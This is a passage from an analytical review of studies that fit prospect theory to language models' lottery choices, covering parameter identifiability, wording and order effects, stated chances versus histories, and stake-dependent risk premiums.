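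Such a high γ could reflect a strong aversion to long shots, but a model that chose only by the worst payoff, or that named K about two times in three regardless of the payoffs, would produce a similar γ on this list. This is because when the weights are this close to zero, the formula mostly compares the worst payoffs, which are $10 for K and $5 for U. For Qwen2.5-7B, the second list gives some evidence that the payoffs do matter, because the predicted rate of choosing K falls from 80% to 60% as the prize in U rises.

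GPT-5-Mini's γ is even harder to interpret because the prompt banned calculating expected values, and multiplying each payoff by its chance is the most direct way to use a stated probability. The γ of 2.888 may therefore describe the shortcut that the model used instead. Wang and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive answers like those in human experiments, and they acknowledge that the ban may have artificially limited the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other reasoning model, had a γ of 0.814 under the same ban, so it didn't affect both models in the same way. Without a condition that allowed the calculation, we can't tell how much either value depends on the ban.

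The estimates of σ reflect noise as well as curved utility, because Wang and colleagues' choice rule has no β, which is the same as fixing it at 1. Noise can therefore look like risk aversion. For example, a risk-neutral model with a β of 0.1 chooses K in 68% of runs in the first row of the first list, where K's expected value is $7.70 higher. A lower σ shrinks the difference in value, so with β fixed at 1 and undistorted chances, the formula predicts 68% in that row when σ is about 0.39.

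### Estimates at the limits

Three of the seven estimates of λ are exactly 0.010 or 4.000, which appear to be the limits of the program's search. An estimate at a limit usually means either that a more extreme value would fit better or that the parameter hardly affects the fit. Taken literally, Qwen2.5-7B's values describe an agent that would accept an even chance of winning $1 or losing $40,000. Wang and colleagues interpret such values as signs of irregular choices, not as stable preferences. The upper limit excludes values that the questionnaire can measure. According to Tanaka and colleagues, someone with a σ of 0.6 who switches at the last row of the third list has a λ between 4.82 and 9.13.

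Narrow confidence intervals don't solve these problems. Llama 3.1 8B fails both criteria, yet the 95% interval for its σ runs only from 0.578 to 0.592. Wang and colleagues computed the intervals with a bootstrap, simulating new choices from the fitted formula and refitting it to them. This measures how much the estimates would vary by chance if the formula were correct, so it can't show that the formula is wrong.

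### Three pairs, three attitudes, the same answers

Ge and colleagues let choice sensitivity vary, so σ no longer had to account for noise. They also gave their three pairs of lotteries to 360 people in the United States and compared the models' and people's choices with a risk-neutral agent's. Across all their questions, including some that showed past outcomes instead of chances, the choices of three leading reasoning models correlated with the risk-neutral choices at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people.

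They then fitted a version of prospect theory with σ, γ and separate choice sensitivities for gains (β_gain) and losses (β_loss). When the prompts stated the chances, most of the leading models had a σ between 0.81 and 0.93 and a γ between 0.80 and 0.89. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with a γ of 2.17.

For GPT-5.1, the estimates were a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81, and the predictions were typically off by about 3 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.001). Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, had a σ of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16, with the same error. Taken as risk attitudes, these estimates are opposites. An agent with GPT-5.1's parameters would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $44 and take a sure $45 instead, while an agent with Olmo's would value it at about $59 and take the gamble.

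But no question in the study was like this one. The table gives the certainty equivalents of both options in each pair for a risk-neutral agent and for agents with the two sets of fitted values:

| First option / second option | Risk neutral | σ = 0.87, γ = 0.81 | σ = 1.33, γ = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 / 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 / 32.64 | 29.94 / 29.50 | 40.57 / 40.01 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 / 3,500 for certain | 4,000 / 3,500 | 3,520 / 3,500 | 4,324 / 3,500 |
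| 10% chance of 7 / 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 1.03 |

All three agents prefer the first option in the first two pairs and the second option in the third. When the payoffs are losses, all three make the opposite choice in every pair. The six questions therefore can't distinguish between these three attitudes if an agent reliably takes the option it values more, though this doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 or Olmo is risk neutral. Every lottery in the study has a single prize, so a change in σ can offset a change in γ.

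Ge and colleagues' other results confirm that the data don't determine GPT-5.1's σ and γ. When they fitted the same choices with a second version of the formula, they got a σ of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16, the same values as for Olmo. They also simulated 1,000 sets of choices from GPT-5.1's first fit, which had a σ of 0.87, and refitted each set. The 95% interval for the refitted σ was 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes 0.87.

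In the first version, the human estimates were a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.79. Most of the models' values are close to these, so Ge and colleagues suggest that people and models have similar risk preferences and probability weighting. But the small difference between 0.79 and 0.81 changes one of the predictions. With the human values, the 80% chance of 5,000 is worth slightly less than 3,500, so the formula predicts the sure amount, whereas with GPT-5.1's values it predicts the gamble. Near these values, the two options in every pair are worth almost the same, so small changes in σ and γ, together with a high β, can produce many different patterns of choice. This may be why so many fits have similar values.

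### How the treatment of losses changes the estimates

The human estimates moved much further in the second version of the formula, which has one β for all choices and a loss aversion parameter, λ:

| Human choices | σ | γ | Sensitivity and loss aversion | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.87 | 0.79 | β_gain = 96, β_loss = 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Second version | 0.04 | 0.13 | β = 0.49, λ = 66 | 0.004 |

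A 50% chance of $100 is worth about $43 under the first set of values and far less than a cent under the second. With a γ of 0.13, the weighting formula even gives a 10% chance more weight than a 50% chance. The two fits have the same error, but the second fit's predictions correlate less closely with the human choices (0.67 against 0.79).

Ge and colleagues attribute the change to a confound between λ and β. When both options are losses, λ multiplies the value of each and β then multiplies the difference between them, so the choice rates depend on λ and β only through their product. A λ of 2 with a β of 10 gives the same predictions as a λ of 1 with a β of 20.

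Choices between gains don't involve λ, so they can supply a separate estimate of β. Dividing the product by this estimate gives a value for λ, but that value shows only how much more reliably the agent chooses between losses than between gains, not whether a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Testing the latter requires gambles that can either win or lose, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* points out, and Ge and colleagues' pairs include none.

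The confound can't fully explain why σ and γ moved so far. Without mixed gambles, the two versions are the same formula, with β_gain = β and β_loss = λ × β, so they can make the same predictions apart from limits on the search. With the first version's σ, γ and β_gain, and with λ at its lower limit of 0.01, the second version would have made almost identical predictions. The three pairs therefore allow at least two very different accounts of the human choices, and the program found a different one each time.

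The sensitivity estimates also describe the group rather than individuals. Ge and colleagues pooled all 360 people, so a β_loss of 0.01 means that the group divided almost evenly on the questions about losses, though each person may have had a clear preference.

λ is even less informative for highly consistent models. In the second version, both λ and β reached their upper limit of 1,000 for GPT-5.1, because increasing either parameter hardly changes the predicted choice rates once they are close to 0% or 100%. An agent with these values would risk losing $1 only for an equal chance of winning about $180 or more, but GPT-5.1 never faced such a gamble.

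Psychologists have found similar problems in studies of people. *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, 2020) showed that the parameters for value and choice sensitivity are strongly correlated in several widely used models, including cumulative prospect theory. In simulations, these correlations made real differences between groups harder to detect. Changing how the formula represents errors reduced the problem. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* reports that the loss-aversion parameter, λ, is the least reliable in prospect theory, and that using few or similar gambles probably makes it less reliable still.

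### Training in mathematical reasoning

Ge and colleagues also compared open models with related versions trained for mathematical reasoning. These are the fits from the first version of the formula, for prompts that stated the chances:

| Model | σ | γ | β_gain | β_loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 403 | 0.001 |
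| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.85 | 56 | 0.01 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.87 | 0.81 | 726 | 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 | 0.041 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In every pair, the model trained for reasoning has much higher choice sensitivity, and the formula predicts its choices far better. σ and γ change little in the two Qwen pairs. They change more in the Olmo pair, but both sets of Olmo values favor the risk-neutral option in all six questions. The table is therefore good evidence that the reasoning models choose more consistently, but weak evidence that training changed their attitude to chance.

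Ge and colleagues suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two kinds of model. They also fitted Olmo models saved after different stages of training, to narrow down where the difference arises. Olmo-3-7B-Think already had a σ of 1.27, a γ of 1.13 and high sensitivity after the first stage, in which it learned from example answers. Later reinforcement learning and training on preferences had no systematic effect.

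The Olmo models complicate this explanation because the conversational version was built from the reasoning version as it stood after that first stage, and so had already received some reasoning training. Further training on conversational examples may have undone the effect. Reasoning models also tend to work through a problem before they answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would choose as consistently without writing out steps.

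Estimates of γ can be unreliable even about whether a model overweights or underweights small chances, as the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show. Its γ in the table is 0.75, which means that it overweights them. In the second version of the formula, its γ is 3.59, which means that it almost ignores them, and the error falls from 0.030 to 0.017. The two versions are equivalent here, so the first could have made the same predictions. The higher value is close to the 3.645 that Wang and colleagues found for the same model with different lotteries. This makes it more likely that there is a consistent pattern in its choices, but the pattern may not be probability weighting. On Ge and colleagues' gain questions, an agent with the second set of values always prefers the option that is more likely to pay, as would a model that compared the chances and ignored the prizes.

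### When γ can count as a trait

Treating γ as a lasting feature of a model requires both a good fit and lotteries on which agents with different values of γ would choose differently. If Ge and colleagues had also asked GPT-5.1 to choose between a sure $45 and an even chance of $100, its answer would have distinguished between its two sets of estimates.

Before researchers use a design on a language model, they can run a parameter recovery test, in which they simulate an agent with known values, fit the formula to its choices and check whether the program returns those values. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes one such test of cumulative prospect theory, in which loss aversion was hard to recover. Ge and colleagues' bootstrap for GPT-5.1 was in effect a recovery test, and the program didn't return the original σ. Some of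 the simulated agents should follow simple rules, such as choosing the gamble with the better worst payoff, to show what γ the program assigns to an agent that doesn't weight chances.

The number of choices matters too, because a design can make a parameter identifiable in principle without measuring it precisely. In one of Helzner's comparisons, adding lotteries with stated chances made a parameter identifiable, but with the same total number of choices, its confidence interval narrowed by only about 0.8%.

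The fitted formula should predict choices between new lotteries better than simple rules do, including a risk-neutral rule with noise and a constant rate of choosing the safer option. Its γ should also stay away from the limits of the search and remain similar when the program starts from different values or treats noise differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't yet have estimates this stable. Wang and colleagues' values imply that it would pay about $23 for a 50% chance of $100, while Ge and colleagues' first set implies about $47. The ban on calculation or the missing β may explain the gap, but even within Ge and colleagues' study, the 95% interval for this model's γ runs from 0.81 to 4.61.

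A precise and stable γ could still measure something other than an attitude to chance. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018) found in experiments that people who paid less attention to the probabilities had more strongly curved weighting functions. A γ below 1 in a language model might likewise mean that the stated chances had little influence on its choices.

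## Changing the wording while the chances stay the same

A researcher can test whether a model uses a stated chance by writing the same chance in a different way. Expected utility theory and prospect theory both calculate a gamble's value from its payoffs and chances, so an even chance of 20 tokens should be worth the same whether the prompt gives the chance as "50%", "0.50" or "5 in 10 times". The square-root agent and the chance-squaring agent from the earlier examples both value this gamble at 5 tokens, whatever the wording. If a model values it at 5 tokens in one wording and 9 in another, no utility function over tokens and no fixed weight for an even chance can explain both values.

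Stable answers don't establish that a model has a real attitude to risk, although unstable answers count against it. A model that always mistakes an even chance for a 25% chance gives the same price however the gamble is worded, and so does a model that calculates the expected value.

### One gamble in many wordings

Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the price list described earlier, which offers a 50% chance of 20 tokens against sure amounts from 5 to 15. In the basic prompt, they tell the model to assess which option is better for it. They leave out the expected value, which they include in their prompts with dollar gambles.

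The researchers changed the prompt in two ways. Structural versions present the same information in a different form. Some write the chance as a decimal or a frequency, some put the options in a table or a block of code, and others imitate legal language, a game show or a detective novel. The paper reports 37 structural versions, but its appendix lists only 31, including the original. Semantic versions add a sentence that shouldn't matter, such as "It is a Tuesday", or one that might sway the model, such as a note that a financial advisor will review the answer. There are 31 of these, also including the original.

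Some of these changes could alter a sensible agent's answers. One added sentence makes the tokens convertible into computing credits, which changes their value. One structural change adds the goal of maximizing tokens, where the original prompt left the goal open. So a small shift in price under these versions would not show that a model lacks a stable attitude to risk.

The researchers also varied the order of the options, the answer format (multiple choice, free text or the structured data format JSON), and whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or each one in a separate prompt. For some models, they compared answers with and without written reasoning beforehand.

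In this task, a risk-neutral model's estimated certainty equivalent is usually about 9.5 tokens instead of 10. The model takes the gamble over a sure 9 and a sure 11 over the gamble, but it values the gamble and a sure 10 equally. If it takes the sure 10, its choices switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5. If it takes the gamble instead, the curve crosses 50% at 10.5.

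Mild risk aversion also produces a result of 9.5, because the steps are a whole token apart. An agent with the human median σ of 0.88 and no probability weighting values the gamble at 9.1 tokens, so it switches between 9 and 10. Adding the human median γ of 0.61 lowers that value to about 7.5 tokens, a large enough difference for the test to detect.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the task to 15 full-size, mini and nano OpenAI models from five generations. They varied the order, the answer format, the presentation and the written reasoning, but did not use the structural and semantic versions. None of these models could reason outside the visible answer.

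Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1's average is close to the 7.5 tokens that the human median parameters predict, but a σ of 0.71 without probability weighting predicts it equally well.

The smaller models changed less steadily. The nano version started at 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation and fell to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. The mini version rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The paper describes 10.02 as risk seeking, but a risk-neutral model that splits the tie evenly would score almost the same. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of 9.5.

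Variation between prompts generally fell over the same generations, and larger models varied less than smaller ones. The mini and nano versions showed some exceptions to the decline, which the researchers cannot explain.

They then tested four leading models from different companies with the full set of rewordings, leaving each model's reasoning at the provider's default setting. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens:

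| | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Structural rewordings | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentences | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or apart | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

The row for repeated runs gives a standard deviation, and the other rows give the largest difference between certainty equivalents. Larger numbers mean less stability, so Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models. The paper calls it the most stable at one point, which contradicts the table and the paper's later description of the other three models as almost perfectly stable.

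A zero doesn't rule out an effect. For the structural rewordings and added sentences, the researchers left out the most variable fifth of the results, so a few versions could have had a large effect that doesn't appear in the table. The one-token steps can also hide small changes, because a model whose true certainty equivalent moved from 9.1 to 9.9 would switch at the same place.

The tie at 10 tokens makes the zero shifts for option order more informative. A risk-neutral model that always took the first option in a tie would have a certainty equivalent of 9.5 in one order and 10.5 in the other. The three stable models showed no shift, so they must have settled the tie the same way in both orders. Opus 5's shift of 0.950 is close to one token, so taking the first option in a tie could explain it. That habit can't explain the difference of 1.459 tokens between seeing the sure amounts together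 and separately.

### Does calculation explain the stability?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable and closer to risk neutral because they increasingly choose by calculating expected value. A 50% chance of 20 has an expected value of 10 however the prompt is worded, so a model that compares 10 with the sure amount should make the same choice each time.

The early GPT models were closer to risk neutral when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. This supports the explanation, because written reasoning gives a model room to calculate. GPT-5.6's average of 9.49 includes the prompts that asked for only an answer, so this model probably doesn't need to write the calculation down. But the calculation is very easy, and it might still need written steps for a lottery with less convenient numbers.

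The early models were also closer to risk neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together. The researchers argue that this format makes it easier to compare each amount with the expected value. But a model that simply switched near the middle of the list would also look risk neutral, because the amounts run from 5 to 15 tokens and the expected value is 10. A list from 2 to 12 tokens would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that calculates expected value would still switch around 10, while one that picks the middle would switch around 7.

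Even a model that calculates may not be using the stated chance. When two payoffs are equally likely, the expected value is their average, so a model could add 20 and 0, divide by two and get the correct answer of 10 while ignoring the "50%". Repeating the test with a 30% chance of 20 would detect this, because the average would still be 10 but the expected value would be 6. There is some evidence that the reasoning models in the study by Ge and colleagues did use the stated chances, because they usually made the risk-neutral choice in pairs with chances such as 10%, 33% and 80%, where averaging the payoffs would not be enough.

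Mikaelson and colleagues tested their explanation on realistic stories in which models often avoided the gamble. If choices are stable because models calculate expected value, cautious choices should shift when the wording changes. This held for stories in which the bad outcome was only a lower quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. In three stories written for the test, rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 of the distance between the gamble's worse and better outcomes, or 15 to 24 points for a gamble between 0 and 100.

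In three matched stories, the same low outcome also triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models were just as cautious in these stories, but the shift was only 0.01 to 0.06, so choices can be stable even when models don't choose by expected value. The researchers tentatively conclude that choices are stable when a prompt leaves only one reasonable rule to follow, whether maximizing a number or never crossing a threshold. In the other stories, the model has to decide each time whether to maximize the quantity or be careful, and a small change in the prompt can affect that decision.

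This revised explanation fits the results better than the original, but it rests on only a few stories and doesn't show that the cautious choices departed from expected utility. If a low outcome closes a bridge, it is much worse than its number reflects, so an agent that maximizes expected utility should avoid the risk in every wording. Some of the instability in the other stories is reasonable too. In a story about agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding a sentence stating what to maximize, and a person who had been unsure of the aim might also change their choice after reading it.

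### Stated chances and past outcomes

A prompt can also convey a chance without stating it, by listing what each option paid in the past. Psychologists have found that people can choose differently when they learn about a gamble from its outcomes instead of a description. Ge and colleagues tested language models for a similar difference, which they call the description–history gap.

They replaced the stated chances in their three pairs of lotteries with histories, which listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. For example, an 80% chance of 5,000 might become a list with sixteen payoffs of 5,000 and four of 0. They generated four histories of each length for every pair, for both gains and losses. This made 48 questions with histories, in addition to the six with stated chances. The models read the histories in the prompt and did not have to try the options themselves.

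The histories came from random draws, so their frequencies often differ from the underlying chances. This matters most for the pair with a 33% chance of 100 and a 34% chance of 96, whose expected values are almost equal. In a history of 20 draws, the second option has the higher average almost half the time. In those cases, a model that calculates correctly from the history would choose differently from one that uses the stated chances, even with the same attitude to risk.

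For this reason, comparing the choices in each format with risk-neutral choices is more informative than comparing the two formats directly. All seven leading models' choices matched the risk-neutral benchmark less closely when the models saw histories. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and much larger for the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models. People's choices, by contrast, matched the benchmark more closely when they saw histories.

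The next table gives the parameters fitted to the choices with histories, and the correlation between each fitted formula's predictions and the actual choices in both formats:

| | σ, histories | γ, histories | Correlation, stated chances | Correlation, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
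| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The three reasoning models at the top all have values very close to risk neutral. For GPT-5.1, these estimates are more convincing than those from stated chances, where σ changed from 0.87 to 1.33 when the researchers used a different version of the formula. With histories, the two versions give 1.01 and 1.04 for σ, and 0.99 and 0.94 for γ. They probably agree more closely here because the random draws produced many different frequencies. If the fit used those frequencies, it had far more distinct lotteries to work with than the original three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates are less reliable, since the second version gives a σ of 0.84 and a γ of 1.24.

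GPT-4.1's γ fell from 2.17 with stated chances to 0.74 with histories, which would mean that it neglects small chances when they are stated and exaggerates them when it is given histories. An attitude to chance should not reverse when only the format changes. But the formula predicts GPT-4.1's choices poorly in both formats, so perhaps neither value describes how it decides.

Longer prompts don't seem to cause the gap. The histories took up little of the models' context windows, and many models came closer to risk-neutral choices with 100 past payoffs than with 20. Conversational models may not count the payoffs accurately and may choose from a rough impression of the list instead. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't ask the models how often each payoff occurred. The answers would show whether a model had misread the history or had read it correctly and chosen by some other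 rule.

### Order and requested explanations

Ge and colleagues measured order consistency by how much a model's choice rate changes when the two options swap places. If a model takes a lottery in 90% of runs when it comes first and in 40% when it comes second, the difference is 0.5. The consistency score is 1 minus the average difference over all questions. Reasoning models scored close to 1, while conversational models' choices depended strongly on order. People were much more like the reasoning models.

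Order effects can make a habit look like noise. If a model always picks option A, averaging the two orders makes it appear to choose each lottery half the time. A fitted formula would then give it a choice sensitivity near zero, even though its answers are perfectly predictable. Researchers should check each order separately before treating low sensitivity as randomness.

Most models made choices closer to risk neutral when asked for one sentence of explanation than when asked for only the letter of their choice. Asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of this shift. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, both kinds of explanation moved choices away from risk neutral.

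Results for the reasoning models were mixed. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models. The mathematical request substantially changed the choices of Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think.

This result may differ from the finding that written reasoning brought early GPT models closer to risk neutral because the studies asked for the answer and the explanation in different orders. Mikaelson and colleagues asked for the reasoning first. Ge and colleagues asked for "'A' or 'B' plus" an explanation, so a model could give the letter first, too early for the calculation to change it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two orders. Their results therefore show that asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation in this form does not reliably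 help, but not that calculation itself fails to help.

Small changes to the opening words had less effect. The researchers compared three versions, beginning "You will be provided with", "Here are" and "Please consider". Across these versions, the choices of different reasoning models correlated at 0.91 on average, compared with 0.31 between reasoning and conversational models. The difference between the two kinds of model therefore did not depend on one phrasing.

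### Words in place of numbers

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* tested whether models choose in the same way when phrases such as "likely" or "doubtful" replace percentages. The comparison requires knowing what percentage each phrase stands for, so the researchers first measured this for each model.

They used the comparison described earlier, between a stated chance of $100 and a worded one, with 14 phrases. A phrase's value is the percentage at which the model chose each option half the time. The table gives some of the results, rounded to whole percentages, with typical human values from an earlier study by Belem and colleagues:

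| | Almost certain | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 80 | 60 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 42 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 58 | 52 | 38 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 42 | 38 | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 65 | 55 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 98 | 50 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 46 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

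Wang and colleagues conclude that the models largely agree on how the phrases rank. Most do, but Qwen2.5-7B treated "very unlikely" as a better chance than "likely". In an earlier version of the experiment with longer phrases, the same model preferred a 15% chance of $100 to an option described as "extremely certain" to win $100. If the model understood the phrase, no attitude to risk can explain that choice, because both options offer the same prize.

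The values may also reflect a tendency to avoid vague wording. Suppose a model treats "likely" as 80% but tends to choose precise numbers over phrases. It might then choose a stated 60% over "likely", which would lower the phrase's measured value. If "likely" and "unlikely" are roughly opposites, their values should add up to about 100%. They add up to 105% for people and 96% for Mistral 7B, but to about 75% or less for the other six models. These low totals could result from either avoiding vague wording or estimating both chances as low.

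The researchers then put the phrases into the Tanaka questionnaire and fitted prospect theory again. They did this only with the five open models, which had to answer without reasoning. They tried phrases in option K alone, in option U alone and in both. The results with phrases in both options were:

| Model | γ, numbers | γ, phrases | R², numbers | R², phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.753 | 1.478 | 0.092 | 0.335 |
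| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 1.332 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.645 | 0.987 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.896 | 1.742 | 0.067 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.867 | 0.664 | 0.225 | 0.088 |

γ crossed 1 in four of the five models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weight of a 10% chance would fall from 0.156 to 0.036, so the model would go from overweighting small chances to neglecting them. σ changed much less, by at most 0.09 in any of the five. Loss aversion was unstable too. Mistral 7B's λ was 0.57 with numbers, 2.26 with phrases in option U and 0.27 with phrases in both options.

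The formula's fit also improved for some models and worsened for others. The two models that had failed the researchers' criteria when the chances were numbers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, passed when both options used phrases. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B did the reverse. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to the change in wording. Qwen2.5-32B's parameters did move less than most, but the formula no longer described its choices well enough for those parameters to mean much.

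The experiment did not keep the chances the same for every model. The two chances in a lottery must add up to 100%, but the values of two phrases usually don't, so the researchers divided each value by the sum of the pair. In Qwen2.5-32B's questionnaire, "somewhat likely" replaced 10% and "almost certain" replaced 90%. The model's values for these phrases were 46% and 97.5%, or 32% and 68% after the adjustment. For a lottery that pays $150 or $5, this raises the expected value from $19.50 to about $51.50. The phrases that replaced 10% had adjusted values of 26% for Llama 3.1 8B, 22% for Mistral 7B, and close to 10% for the two smaller Qwen models.

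The researchers used the adjusted chances when they fitted the formula, so a larger chance should not by itself change γ. However, the adjustment assumes that the model makes the same correction when it reads the lottery. Saying that an option is "somewhat likely" to pay one amount and "almost certain" to pay another doesn't describe two mutually exclusive outcomes. A model might reasonably respond by looking only at the payoffs, which would change the fitted γ even if the model's attitude to chance had stayed the same.

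This objection applies less to Qwen2.5-14B, because its phrases had adjusted values of 11% and 89% in place of 10% and 90%, and 32% and 68% in place of 30% and 70%. Its γ still rose from 0.896 to 1.742, but the fit with numerical chances was too poor for 0.896 to be a reliable baseline. The experiment gives good reason not to treat these models' γ as a fixed trait, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from the wording alone.

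### Calculating an expected value and acting on it

If calculating makes newer models more stable, older models might have been unstable because they couldn't calculate. To check this, Mikaelson and colleagues examined the written reasoning of older and newer models from seven families, using realistic stories and a token gamble with money attached. Two other language models classified all 13,538 answers that chose the option with the lower expected value, along with a sample of answers that chose the higher one. The classifiers were not told which model had written each answer.

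Most older models worked out the expected value of each option and then chose the one with the lower value. Every model except GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%) gave an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and the figure was rarely wrong. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 gave details of the story more weight than the numbers more often than their successors did.

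Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never mentioned the circumstances of the decision was higher for the newer model than for the older one in all seven families. In the GPT family, it rose from 35% to 93%. The newer model also chose the option with the lower expected value less often in every family except GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Written reasoning may not show what determined a choice, as the researchers acknowledge. If it is roughly accurate, though, the generations differed in these stories mainly in how they used the result of the calculation, rather than in their ability to calculate. In the simple token gamble, by contrast, early GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they had room to reason. Difficulty with calculation may have kept models from risk neutrality when they had to answer at once, and the story's influence may have done so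 when they could write at length.

Calculation can remove much of the distortion caused by option order, answer format and irrelevant wording, and the largest part of GPT-4.1's caution toward an even gamble had disappeared by GPT-5.1. These distortions are therefore poor evidence of a lasting attitude to chance in the older models. But the change doesn't show that the newer models prefer to be risk neutral. A model may calculate expected value simply because a bare gamble looks like an arithmetic problem, and an agent with curved utility could calculate just as accurately and reach a different answer.

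A researcher could test this by adding a goal that conflicts with maximizing expected value. Suppose the player needs 12 tokens to stay in the game and must choose between a sure 11 and a 50% chance of 20. The sure 11 has the higher expected value, but only the gamble can keep the player in the game. A model that takes the 11 is maximizing expected value out of habit, while one that gambles is using the stated chance to pursue the goal.

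## Changing the payoffs while the odds stay even

One way to look for curved utility is to raise a gamble's payoffs while keeping its chances fixed. If every gamble is a coin flip, a fixed weighting function always gives the better payoff the same weight, w(0.5). A change in the agent's caution must then come from something else, such as the shape of its utility function. Mikaelson and colleagues used even odds in all their experiments, and varied the size of the payoffs, who receives them and what they are for.

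### Stakes from $10 to $10 million

In the stakes experiment, each lottery paid either half or one and a half times its expected value. The smallest paid $5 or $15 and the largest $5 million or $15 million. The models accepted or rejected 41 sure amounts between the two payoffs, 50 times each. These are the approximate risk premiums, as a share of the expected value:

| Model | Expected value of $10 | Expected value of $10 million |
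|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |

The largest possible premium in this design is 50%, which an agent would show if it valued the gamble at its worse payoff. Sonnet 5's premium is about half that, and it gives up $2.4 million of expected value for certainty. The prompt included the expected value, so harder arithmetic does not explain why the four models became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect risk neutrality in the 20-token gamble does not carry over to large sums of money.

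### Why power utility predicts a constant percentage

Suppose an agent has the utility function x^σ and gives the better prize a weight of w. For a lottery with expected value E, its certainty equivalent c satisfies

c^σ = w × (1.5E)^σ + (1 − w) × (0.5E)^σ,

and therefore

c = E × [w × 1.5^σ + (1 − w) × 0.5^σ]^(1/σ).

The expression in brackets does not contain E, so the certainty equivalent is the same share of the expected value at every stake. With the human median parameters, that share is 90.5%, so the agent would value the smallest lottery at $9.05 and the largest at $9.05 million, a premium of 9.5% in both cases. Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017), in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*, make the same argument for lotteries in general. The four models' premiums rise with the stake, so no combination of σ and a fixed weighting function, including the standard version of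 prospect theory, can explain them.

The argument assumes that utility depends on the payoff alone. If the agent adds the payoff to its existing wealth, the percentage premium can rise as the payoffs grow. For example, someone with logarithmic utility and $100,000 in savings has a premium of almost zero for the $10 lottery and 13.2% for the $10 million one.

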